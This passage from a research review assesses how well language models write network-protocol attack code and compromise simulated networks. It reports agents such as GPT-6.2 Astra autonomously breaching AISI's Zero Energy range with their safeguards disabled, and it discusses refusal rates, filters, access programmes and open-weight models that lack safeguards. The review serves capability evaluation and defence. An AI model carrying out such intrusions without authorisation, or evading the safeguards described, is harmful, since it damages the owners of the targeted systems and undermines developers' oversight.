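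To deal with this, Zhang and colleagues grouped related passages, wrote instructions specific to mobile protocols and combined several models' answers by majority vote. Their best F1 score for transitions was 91.14%. This isn't comparable with the 37.8% in PSMBench, because the protocols, models and reference answers all differ. But the result suggests that an expert can make up for much of a specification's obscurity by preparing the text and instructions well.

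### Public example code

Models might do better with popular protocols because they have seen more programs that use them, but this doesn't easily explain why TCP, one of the most widely used protocols, caused more trouble than ICMP. Ma and colleagues also succeeded with protocols they had invented, which shows that public code isn't essential. Their agent needed examples and a code template, but a user can supply those.

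Training on program code in general has had mixed effects. In Barry and colleagues' study, CodeLlama named the correct incoming router interface in 22 of 100 cases, compared with one for Llama 2, the general model it was based on. CodeGemma got six right, and its base model, Gemma, got seven. None of these scores was high enough to rule out chance, and the comparison does not show how much code for a particular protocol a model had seen.

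Familiar code can also lead a model to the wrong protocol. Programmable logic controllers are small computers that run industrial machinery, and different manufacturers' controllers often use different protocols. In *Real Package, Wrong Controller*, Rashid, Hira and Rath (2026) checked whether each of 883 Python scripts used a software library that suited the manufacturer it was supposed to target. Models had written the scripts for an earlier study of attacks on such controllers.

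Of the 833 scripts with a single clear target, 118 (14.2%) communicated with the controller through a library documented only for another manufacturer's protocol. The rate rises to 20.4% when the count includes scripts that named several manufacturers and scripts that imported the wrong library without using it to communicate. The libraries and most of the functions the scripts call are real, so a check for invented names would miss nearly all the errors.

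A plausible explanation is that models use the library that appears most often in their training data, but Rashid and colleagues didn't test this. Every mismatch involved one of two libraries, which seems consistent with that explanation, but their checker covered only seven of 24 common industrial packages, so it couldn't have found mismatches involving the others.

The 14.2% figure also depends on how the researchers identified the target. For the 318 scripts that named a manufacturer in both the file name and the code, the mismatch rate was 23.9% based on the file name and 11.6% based on the code. It is unclear whether people make this mistake less often. None of the 28 human-written files that the researchers could check contained it, but most of the human-written collection was library code and tests, which naturally use the right protocol.

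### Timing and disagreement between machines

Attacks that depend on several machines seem harder to program than attacks that depend on one, but ProtoArena can't test this because it includes no single-machine attacks.

The differences within ProtoArena don't follow a simple pattern either. Message smuggling depends on two machines interpreting the same data differently, yet models given only the goal succeeded with it more often than with any other kind of attack. Miao and colleagues report no separate result for attacks that depend on precise timing.

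Protocol and attack type also overlap. All four single sign-on environments involve forgery or bypassing authentication, while none of the 22 DNS environments has that as its main category. The high score for single sign-on could therefore come from the protocol, the kind of attack or those four environments being easy. Researchers could measure the effect of timing by repeating the same task with longer and shorter periods in which the correct message must arrive, but ProtoArena does not include this comparison.

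### Whether the model can see what went wrong

An agent can fix its program only if it understands why the program failed, and for network code the evidence is often in a packet capture. In *Do LLMs Understand Network Traces?*, Gosálvez-White, Magán-Carrión and colleagues (2026) tested how well four models read captures of ordinary office-type traffic. They converted the captures to text and asked the models 19 questions about four protocols: IPv4, TCP, ARP (which finds the hardware address for an IP address) and UDP (which sends separate messages without opening a connection).

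Each model answered from a general summary of all the packets and from a filtered version that contained only the relevant protocol and gave more detail about its fields. A fifth model marked the answers. On a separate set of 608 answers, it agreed with a human marker 95.1% of the time.

Qwen 2.5 72B did best. The table shows how many of its answers were completely correct when the unfiltered capture filled half or all of the available space (about 180 or 360 packets in the first run).

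| Protocol | Half, unfiltered | Half, filtered | Full, unfiltered | Full, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARP | 86.7% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 66.7% |
| IPv4 | 25.0% | 45.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| TCP and UDP | 65.0% | 60.0% | 30.0% | 43.3% |
| All questions | 60.0% | 58.9% | 39.0% | 46.3% |

These results don't follow the division between stateless and stateful protocols. With the shorter capture, the model did worse on IPv4 than on TCP and UDP, probably because some of the IPv4 questions asked for complete lists of addresses with packet counts. Most of its IPv4 answers were partly right. An apparent difference between protocols can therefore come from the type of question.

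Filtering reduced the text by about 60% on average and helped most when the capture was long. But if the capture contained no packets of the relevant protocol, the filtered table was empty, and three of the four models often answered with column headings or invented values, which may explain the lower ARP scores. The filtered TCP table also left out IP addresses, so a model couldn't distinguish two connections that used the same ports.

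All the models, including the large ones, had difficulty counting packets. They also had trouble following events across several packets, and sometimes reported that a connection had opened when the other machine had refused or ignored it.

A mistake like that can prevent an agent from repairing its code. Suppose a program swaps the bytes of port 80, tries to connect to port 20480, and gets a reset from the server. An agent that reads the capture correctly will detect the refusal and perhaps the strange port number. If it misreads the capture as showing an open connection, it will look for the fault in the web request that should come next. Changing that code can't help, because it is already correct. The next capture will show the same refusal, and the agent may well misread it again. Extra attempts therefore help little unless the agent gets better evidence or reads it in another way.

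Gosálvez-White and colleagues tested only older open-weight models and gave them the captures as text. A current agent can run a program that filters the packets and counts them exactly, which should avoid many of these errors. The agent must still select the right information, and even an expert can easily leave out something important, as the filter that removed the IP addresses shows.

### Mobile, industrial and wireless devices

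Good feedback may explain some of the success of an agent that tests mobile phones. In *5uGUE*, Hua, Udeshi and colleagues (2026) connected the agent to a small radio test station that sent altered messages to five commercial 5G phones. After each test, the agent received feedback on whether the phone's modem had crashed, how many messages had been altered and whether the phone had entered a new state.

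The number of altered messages is particularly useful. If it is zero, the test never took effect. If it is above zero and nothing crashed, the phone handled the messages safely. An agent that received no feedback couldn't tell these cases apart.

The agent's best runs caused 167 crashes, 31 of them distinct. The best runs of 5Ghoul, an earlier testing tool, caused 13, six of them distinct. But the agent could also search the web for earlier research, so the comparison doesn't show how much the feedback contributed. Other researchers had already reported 44 of the 46 distinct crashes found across all the experiments. The modem maker MediaTek confirmed the two new ones as serious vulnerabilities.

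Hua and colleagues adapted the agent to Bluetooth with few changes to its code, and it found an average of 1.6 distinct crashes. This average doesn't show that Bluetooth is harder than 5G, because the devices differ and the 5G figure is a total from the best runs. Causing a crash is easier than completing a correct protocol exchange, and existing software handled the rest of the connection.

Agents are more limited in what they can learn by trial and error on real equipment, because a mistake can break it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to develop an attack on an industrial controller. It took eight hours to get working code, and the researchers had to help the model past false leads and dead ends. When the model later tried to improve the attack, it left the controller unusable. A simulated network can be restarted after such a mistake, but a broken controller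 has to be repaired or replaced.

There is little evidence about industrial protocols beyond this one case and the study of mismatched libraries. *PLCBench* (2026) tests whether agents that already have access to a controller can cause lasting physical effects, which is a different skill from getting the protocol right.

There is even less evidence on Wi-Fi. *WiFiPenTester* (2026) presents an AI assistant for authorised Wi-Fi testing, but PSMBench excludes Wi-Fi because Wi-Fi specifications often exceed 1,000 pages. No study appears to test the same models on matching tasks for industrial, wireless and ordinary internet protocols, so it isn't known whether models are worse at the specialised ones.

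### When the test network causes the difference

A fault in the test network can look like a weakness in the model. One example comes from *LLM-Assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis* (Hasui, Matsugaya and colleagues, June 2026), a study of Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices and uses them for denial-of-service attacks. Such malware waits for orders from a control server. The server has often disappeared by the time defenders obtain a copy of the malware, so they can't observe what it does.

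The researchers had a model analyse Mirai and write a replacement control server for use on a closed network. They then used the new server to make the malware produce ten types of traffic, and compared the packets with those produced under the original server. GRE, which appears in the results, is a protocol that carries one packet inside another. The results were as follows:

| Protocol | Types tested | Fully reproduced |
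|---|---|---|
| UDP | 3 | 3 |
| TCP | 3 | 2, and the third partly |
| GRE | 2 | 2 |
| DNS | 1 | 0 |
| HTTP | 1 | 0 |

This table doesn't measure how well the model writes DNS or HTTP code, because the model didn't write the code that produced any of this traffic. That code was already in the malware, and the model's server only sent the orders. The results therefore don't show that models can handle low-level protocols but not DNS or the web. Nor do they support the explanation based on conversation state, although the pattern seems to fit it.

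Hasui and colleagues attribute the two failures to the closed network, which had no DNS or web server. The malware apparently couldn't start without a response from these servers. The explanation is convincing, but the researchers didn't add the missing servers and try again. They also don't report whether the original control server produced DNS and HTTP traffic on the same network, which would have been an easy way to check.

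They repeated the experiment with a modified version of Mirai and got the same ten results. They regard this as support for their explanation, but a fault shared by both control servers could have produced the same pattern.

Repetition can also make a false difference between protocols look more convincing. If the three incomplete results had fallen at random among the ten types, DNS and HTTP would both have been among them one time in 15. If six incomplete results had fallen at random among 20 runs, all four DNS and HTTP runs would have been among them only about one time in 320. The second experiment makes chance a much less likely explanation, but it doesn't help to show whether the model or the network caused the difference.

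The modified version also tested whether the model was relying on memorized details, which was possible because Mirai's source code has been public since 2016. The researchers changed several identifying values, and the model recovered all the new ones, so it can't simply have reproduced the published code. But the program's overall structure was still Mirai's, which may have helped the model find those values.

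Two early failures in this experiment came from the researchers' setup rather than the model's reasoning. In one, the model reported an old network address that the researchers had accidentally left in the program. In the other, it missed a value because its analysis tool didn't give it access to the relevant data. The model found the value once the researchers extended the tool. This is only one case, but it shows that giving a model more information can turn a failure into a success.

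ProtoArena is better protected against such errors because experts had already tried the attacks, and Miao and colleagues reran attempts affected by tool errors or faults in the environment. A missing service is therefore unlikely to explain the low email scores, although the email environments may still be unusually difficult.

### Which explanations are best supported

Conversation state is the best-supported explanation for the difference in reliability between ICMP and TCP code. It fits the errors in the generated TCP programs and the models' difficulty with state transitions. There is also good evidence that models miss rules that a specification only implies, but most of it comes from one protocol.

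Visible failures clearly help an agent repair its code. They may also explain why some protocols go better than others, but this is still a conjecture because nobody has compared protocols with equally good feedback. The evidence that public example code explains the difference is weaker, given the trouble with TCP and the success with unpublished protocols. Timing and disagreement between machines are plausible explanations but untested. The test environment is the first explanation to rule out, since a missing server can produce a large, repeatable difference between protocols.

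Researchers could separate several of these factors with a harmless experiment in which they invent a simple request-and-reply protocol and write several versions of it. In one version, each request would have to include a number from the previous reply. In another, the specification would imply a rule instead of stating it. In a third, the receiver would ignore mistakes instead of reporting them. If the same models wrote programs for every version, differences in their success rates would be much easier to explain than the gap between ICMP and TCP.

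## What do models achieve against whole simulated networks?

In 2025, language models with only ordinary command-line tools rarely completed an attack on a simulated company network. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models worked without human help, but no humans were defending the network, and AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards off.

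In a cyber range, an agent has only a goal, such as gaining control of a particular server, and must find its own route, whereas a coding task specifies what the program should do. At each step the agent can use an existing tool, write a program or try a different route. Its mistakes also carry over to later steps. If it copies a password with one letter wrong, every later login with that password will fail, and the agent may look for a fault in the server, the network or its own code before it checks the password.

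Real break-ins often involve many machines. In the 2017 attack on the credit-reporting company Equifax, the attackers started on two web servers and took data from 48 databases, as Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) recount in *Incalmo*. A range, or simulated network, can test whether an agent can carry out this kind of attack, but the agent may succeed without building any packets.

### Near misses in an enterprise network

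Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, tested models on a public training lab with five Windows machines and many deliberate weaknesses. The lab's network ran Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and permissions. The agent started inside the network, as if it had already got past the outer defences. OpenAI's o1 planned the attack, and GPT-4o turned each task into commands and ran them.

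Happe and Cito ran the system six times and stopped each run after two hours. The system took over one to three user accounts in each run. Across the six runs, it made 11 takeovers but reached only five different accounts. Model use cost $23.16 per run on average, or about $12.63 per takeover.

Professional penetration testers read the logs and found an average of 6.5 leads per run that the system had noted but never followed up. In one near miss, it read a message containing a password hint but didn't recognise the hint. It also got stuck in every run, setting itself the same task more than five times in a row while other leads remained unexplored.

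On average, 35.9% of its commands were also invalid, usually because a parameter was missing or malformed. One password tool failed in 32 of 34 uses because the model gave it data in the wrong format. Some tools accepted a malformed value and then reported a network error, which could mislead the model about the cause, much as a missing server response can mislead an agent that builds its own packets.

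The leads suggest the system would have captured more accounts with more time, but nobody checked how many of the leads would have worked. The models may also have seen descriptions of the training lab, since it is public. Happe and Cito later extended the study to five model configurations with six runs each. They published the logs and set-up instructions in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks? — RCR Report* (2026) so that others could repeat the study.

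### Translating plans into commands

Singer and colleagues separated planning from execution more completely. Their system, Incalmo, places a layer of software between the model and the network. The model chooses a general task, such as searching part of the network for machines, and a specialised program carries it out with established tools. Other software keeps track of what the attack has found and which machines it controls, so the model can look these up instead of searching through pages of old output.

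The first experiments used ten networks of 25 to 50 machines, including a simulation of the Equifax breach. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the project with Carnegie Mellon University, reports that none of six models completed an attack without Incalmo. The best result without it came from Claude Sonnet 3.5, which copied a single file. With Incalmo, models fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four more. These counts appear to combine the six models' results, so perhaps no single model compromised all nine, even partly.

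A later version of the study tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 40 networks. The model obtained at least one important machine or piece of data in 37 of them with Incalmo, but in only three with a command line and instructions written with an expert's help. Successful attacks with Incalmo took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15. The model was the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the software around it.

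To find out why models failed without the layer, Singer and colleagues compared the logs with reference solutions and found that the models had completed between 1% and 30% of the necessary tasks. The models spent time on irrelevant work, wrote incorrect commands, and used fragile methods to keep control of captured machines. Old output also filled their working memory. With Incalmo, even the small Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded in most of the networks, so carrying out the steps seems to have been a bigger obstacle than planning them.

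The model was still useful. Caldera, a conventional attack-simulation tool with more than 1,000 built-in actions and no language model, made little progress on the ten networks where the researchers tried it. But Caldera's actions differ from Incalmo's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the model's contribution.

The 37 successes also depended on favourable conditions. The attacks used known weaknesses. Anthropic notes that the networks in the first experiments had no active defences and that the researchers had designed some of Incalmo's tools for those scenarios. A network that required a tool Incalmo lacked could have been much harder to attack.

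### Which stage goes wrong?

A failed attack may result from a bad choice of target or from a faulty program. To separate these causes, *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divided attacks on 12 vulnerable web applications into stages. At each stage, it gave nine models the correct result of the previous one, so that an early mistake couldn't affect a later score. The study included more than 3,000 such tests.

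Models had particular trouble writing the attack programs. On average, 69% of the programs ran without syntax errors, but only 26% had the intended effect. Nearly half of the failed programs lacked required parameters. In about a third, the model had changed or removed unusual characters that the program needed, apparently because they looked like mistakes. When given the error messages, the models repaired about 60% of 36 broken programs, but this test only checked that the repaired programs ran.

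When models ranked which weaknesses to attack next, their rankings had a correlation of 0.25 with the experts', where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The models therefore ranked the options poorly. Yang and colleagues also describe this result as a success rate of about 25%, but the correlation doesn't measure how often the models chose correctly.

The researchers then ran complete attacks with GPT-4o. Each system made 36 attempts, three on each of the 12 applications. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

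| System | Who carried out the steps | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | Human experts, following its suggestions | 14 (39%) |
| PentestGPT, automated | Software | 11 (31%) |
| Fixed sequence of stages | Software | 11 (31%) |
| VulnBot | Software | 2 (6%) |
| PentestAgent | Software | 1 (3%) |

The simple fixed sequence did far better than VulnBot and PentestAgent, which let the model plan the whole attack and often skipped collecting possible weaknesses. When Yang and colleagues gave the fixed sequence the experts' answers for everything except writing and repairing the programs, its success rate rose from 31% to 67%. That would mean poor choices and faulty programs each caused about a third of the runs to fail. The exact shares are uncertain because the 67% conflicts with another of their results. They also report that this version always succeeded on seven applications and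 sometimes on the other five, which implies at least 26 successes in 36 runs, or 72%.

Complete attacks can succeed more often than the average attack program because the system may repair a program or try another weakness. *PentestEval*'s targets were separate web applications, so it doesn't measure how well models move through a network.

### The Last Ones

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an anonymous summary of AISI's tests, reports that the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 14 hours. It also reports that the best earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged about 15.6 steps, at about £65 per attempt.

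Yellow reports in *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* that Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts and a newer version did so in six of ten. Those numbers alone are weak evidence that the newer version was better, since two models that each succeed about 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts each about one time in four. The newer version also solved an industrial range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had solved.

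OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones soon afterwards, in three of ten attempts according to Yellow and two of ten according to gentic.news. With so few attempts, either result is compatible with GPT-5.5 being as good as the first version of Mythos Preview.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive research. Its accounts and machines are divided into three separate parts, and its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that looks for attacks on individual machines. AISI also didn't plant a route through the network, so the agents had to find their own.

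The agents started on a machine with security-testing tools and access to the network, but no password for it. To succeed, an agent had to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part of the network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) draws on AISI's technical report for the goal, times and costs. *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the number of runs.

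| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

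Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% Wilson interval of 76% to 100%, and 11 in 11 give 74% to 100%. These intervals estimate the models' success rates against Zero Energy only, because AISI tested no other network. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is still too large to be due to chance.

AISI says that the two successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and "built or repaired their own tools". Their work drew on protocol analysis, cryptography and operating system internals. Models had not behaved this way on AISI's earlier ranges, and in 2025 they often couldn't give an existing tool the right parameters.

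#### What made the test easier

A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. They could pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The 12 successes therefore don't show how often GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded from the planned starting point.

Zero Energy's machines had automatic protection, but no security team or AI system investigated alerts or shut the attacker out. This matters because a typical attack takes 15 hours, long enough that a real team might notice the attacker's failed experiments and close the route.

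AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the public versions with those safeguards on. Windows' virtualization-based security, which helps protect stored passwords, was off because it didn't work well inside the simulation. The machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later.

Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems, and some of these differences from a real company could make it either easier or harder to attack. A company's cloud services might be harder to enter, but users and neglected systems often create extra openings. AISI adds that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human operator might improve the models' results, so even a perfect score isn't an upper limit on what they could do. The NCSC responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin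 (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

#### Other ranges and models

Other tests also show an improvement, but with lower scores. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in an average of 59% of attempts on CyScenarioBench, the company's private set of long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another Irregular test, in which models look for unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

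*RangeFactory* (August 2026) describes a much larger set of 1,148 ranges, which combine 287 attack sequences with four versions of the surrounding network. It tests agents with three amounts of information. Giving them a map of the network as well as the goal made only a modest difference. Adding the target services, their known weaknesses and the necessary passwords helped all four models tested, but even with this information the best model failed on nearly half of the ranges. In larger networks, agents were moderately less successful and spent much more effort exploring irrelevant machines.

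The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models against a realistic company network and scored them from the network's own logs. Its report, *The Offensive Frontier*, concludes that a leading model can carry out a complete attack without human help. But The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that nine frontier models all scored zero when they had to find a real, unfamiliar flaw in a large software library. Nearly all the models did well when the researchers had planted the flaw. Combining weaknesses across a network is a different task from finding one flaw in a large program, so these results don't contradict Zero Energy.

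### Why the range scores are so much higher than the protocol scores

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy every time. In ProtoArena, the best model turned known protocol attacks into working programs in 49% of environments when given full guidance and in 12.5% when given only the goal. Several differences between the tests could explain this gap, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

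The models are the most obvious difference. None of the five tested in ProtoArena came from OpenAI. In Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and its successors always succeeded, which shows how much the choice of model can matter. It is reasonable to expect GPT-6.2 Astra to do better in ProtoArena than the five models did, but no one appears to have published such a test.

Time limits affect range scores. If AISI had stopped its runs after two hours, as Happe and Cito did, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored zero out of 12, because even its fastest run took more than five hours. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), more than 50 times the average of about 1.3 million in the 2025 enterprise study, and cost about seven times as much. It is unknown whether more time would help as much with protocol attacks. It might not, because some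 ProtoArena tasks also limit the number of attempts.

Tools have a well-established effect on models' scores in ranges. Incalmo raised the same model's score from three networks to 37, and inexpensive software around the models changed their ranking in Booz Allen's test. Company networks also suit existing tools well. The agent in the 2025 enterprise study used 72 command-line programs, and its developers hadn't needed to write most of them. An attack that depends on how two particular DNS servers interact may have no ready-made tool, so the agent has to write more of the code itself. This probably lowers ProtoArena's scores, but nobody has measured by how much.

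The two kinds of test also accept different solutions. In Zero Energy, an agent succeeds by any route that leads to the research machines. ProtoArena accepts only the intended effect, caused by the intended mechanism. If an agent has *k* independent routes and each works with probability *p*, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With *p* at 12.5% and ten routes, the chance that at least one works is 74%. An attack that needed three such stages in a row would still succeed only about 40% of the time (0.74³), so alternative routes alone can't easily explain a perfect score. This explanation is also an inference, because the number of workable routes through Zero Energy is unknown and no study appears to have varied that number while keeping everything else the same.

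An agent can solve some ranges with very little new packet-level code. Incalmo shows this directly, because its own software carries out the steps. The enterprise study also suggests it, since its agent relied mainly on existing tools. The same may not be true of Zero Energy, where the models analysed protocols and built some of their tools. AISI's description doesn't separate tools that construct packets from other programs, so the work could have involved a little traffic crafting or a lot.

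This uncertainty matters less to a company than to someone measuring programming skill. An attacker who can reach the same data with a stolen password doesn't need a difficult protocol attack, so a low ProtoArena score is little reassurance that a model couldn't break in.

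## How far do refusals and access rules limit this use?

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy with its cyber safeguards off, but ordinary customers get the model with them on. Judging by OpenAI's own tests, a company's safeguards can stop nearly all advanced attack requests, though they also block some legitimate work. Safeguards offer much less protection with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and the best of these are only months behind the best closed models.

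### Why network code is hard to police

A request for dual-use code often gives no more evidence of the user's purpose than the code does. A shop might ask for a program that opens many connections to its web server, to check that the site can handle the traffic from a sale, and a rival could use the same program to attack the site. The request may not include the target's address, because the user can enter it when the program runs.

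Requests to look for weaknesses are just as ambiguous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user might plan to fix the software or to attack people who run it.

Because a single request reveals so little, companies combine several safeguards that draw on different information.

| Safeguard | What it relies on | What it can do | Main weakness |
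|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The conversation | Decline to help | The model can't check who owns the target |
| Filter | The text of requests or answers | Block the exchange or pass it to a weaker model | Harmful and legitimate requests can look the same |
| Account monitoring | Activity over time | Suspend a user or a whole organisation | Some harm may occur before the suspension |
| Verified access | The user's identity and stated work | Relax the other safeguards for approved users | An approved user may still misuse the model |

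Developers train models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal passwords, and some also use separate software to filter requests. According to AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 with filters that scan each request before the model can respond. OpenAI tried a milder approach with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, its filters sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, so users still got an answer, but from a less capable model with weaker attack skills.

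OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes how the company monitors businesses that build its models into their own software. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off access. If the business labels each of its users separately, OpenAI may cut off only one user, after a human review and warnings. Without those labels, one person's activity can cause the whole business to lose access.

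Even an accurate filter can block more legitimate requests than harmful ones, because most people who ask for network code mean no harm. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests are malicious, and a filter catches 90% of those but also blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks 90 malicious requests and 999 legitimate ones, so about 92% of the blocked requests are legitimate. These numbers are only illustrative, since OpenAI publishes no error rate for its checks. OpenAI expects the checks to affect only a small portion of traffic, but that portion could include a large share of security work.

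### What the companies allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit breaking into or damaging another person's system, as well as "malicious or abusive cyber activity" in general. They don't mention denial of service or scanning by name. (Scanning means sending packets to many addresses or ports to find out which ones respond.)

OpenAI's August 2026 terms for verified businesses are more specific, and class denial-of-service activity, unauthorised access and malware as abuse. They allow research, education and authorised security testing, as long as the work doesn't cause real harm, target live systems without permission or give practical help to abusers. OpenAI treats large-scale scanning as dual use, so whether a scan is acceptable depends mainly on who owns the network and what they have agreed to.

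Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers three levels of access to security workers.

| Level | Main permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
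| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks at all three levels. Network engineers sometimes increase traffic to their own servers until the servers stop responding, to measure their capacity. Anthropic probably doesn't consider an ordinary load test an attack, but the rules don't define the boundary between the two.

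Verified users face other bans. According to Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, Anthropic announced on 8 December 2026 that it would not allow any customer to use Claude to research ways of breaking encryption.

The December 2024 version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* prohibits content that helps spread malware or disrupt other people's services. It allows Google to make exceptions, for example for education.

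#### How companies check applicants

AI companies can't tell from a network packet whether its sender has permission to send it, so they ask people who apply for access. Anthropic requires a company's in-house attack testers to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Applicants must also supply evidence of skill or experience, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. A firm that tests its clients' networks needs a further approval for that service. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level of access together with the US government.

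Approval doesn't end the monitoring. Anthropic normally keeps verified users' data so that it can look for misuse, although some organisations have an exemption.

OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the filters on OpenAI's general models, while Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specially for security work (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, went at first to only a small number of approved customers (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026). OpenAI rates the model's cyber capability as Critical, one level above its predecessor's. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* also describes the model as "trained to stay within authorized scope", which addresses a different danger, that an agent will attack outsiders its user never meant to involve.

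These checks establish a user's identity but can't guarantee how that person will behave. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says they are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Someone could also steal an approved account. OpenAI has therefore required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys since September 2026, and Anthropic makes organisations confirm that they use multi-factor login and replace their access keys at least every seven days.

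### How often models refuse

In tests with the 2024 benchmark RMCBench, models refused an average of about 29% of malicious-code requests. In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that models refused an average of about 61% of requests in their benchmark MalwareBench, but only 40% when the requests were adversarial. The models in both tests are now old, and companies have since added many of the safeguards described above.

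In August 2026, OpenAI published newer figures on how often its models responded to advanced attack requests, such as requests to bypass a login or combine several weaknesses.

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly all the protection in this test came from its trained refusals. Filters may still be important for requests that the model doesn't recognise as harmful. The first level of verification also makes little difference for this kind of request. A defender with Daybreak Blue would still get a refusal 98% of the time.

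OpenAI chose requests that were especially likely to cause trouble, so the model's refusal of nearly all of them is not a general refusal rate. The same model, also with Daybreak Blue access, carried out offensive work in the standard version of ExploitBench, which tests whether an agent can turn known flaws in a browser component into full attacks. It did best of the models OpenAI compared on that test. Neither test gives a separate result for network protocols.

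#### Willing but unable

The ExploitBench result also shows that a more willing model isn't necessarily more capable, since GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber. An older study separates willingness from capability more clearly. In *Good News for Script Kiddies?* (2025), Jin, Fu and Li asked models to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a weakness, for altered versions of five security exercises. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were generally willing to help, but no model produced a working exploit. Five exercises are too few to show that the models were incapable of it, because even a model with a 40% chance of solving each exercise would fail all five about one time in 13.

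The chance that a request produces a working attack program is

P(working program) = P(model helps) × P(program works, given that it helps).

Refusals make little difference if the code a model writes almost never works. But if it works half the time, a model that helps with 95% of requests produces a working program for 47.5% of them, while one that helps with 2% does so for 1%. Refusals therefore matter more as models become more skilled, and a low rate of working attacks in an old study does not justify relaxing refusals now.

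### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests and suspend accounts. It can't do either when other people run their own copies of an open-weight model. Users can also remove the refusals the developer trained into the model, and the developer can't recall it, as AISI points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

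In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks on simulated networks, but it was less capable than the best models in these tests. On The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

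The testers had disabled the US models' filters, so this comparison measures ability. Someone without approved access would get less help from those models than the testers did, so the practical gap is smaller than the measured one.

In traffic crafting, Kimi K3 came second only to Claude Opus 4.8 among the five models that ProtoArena tested with full guidance.

#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

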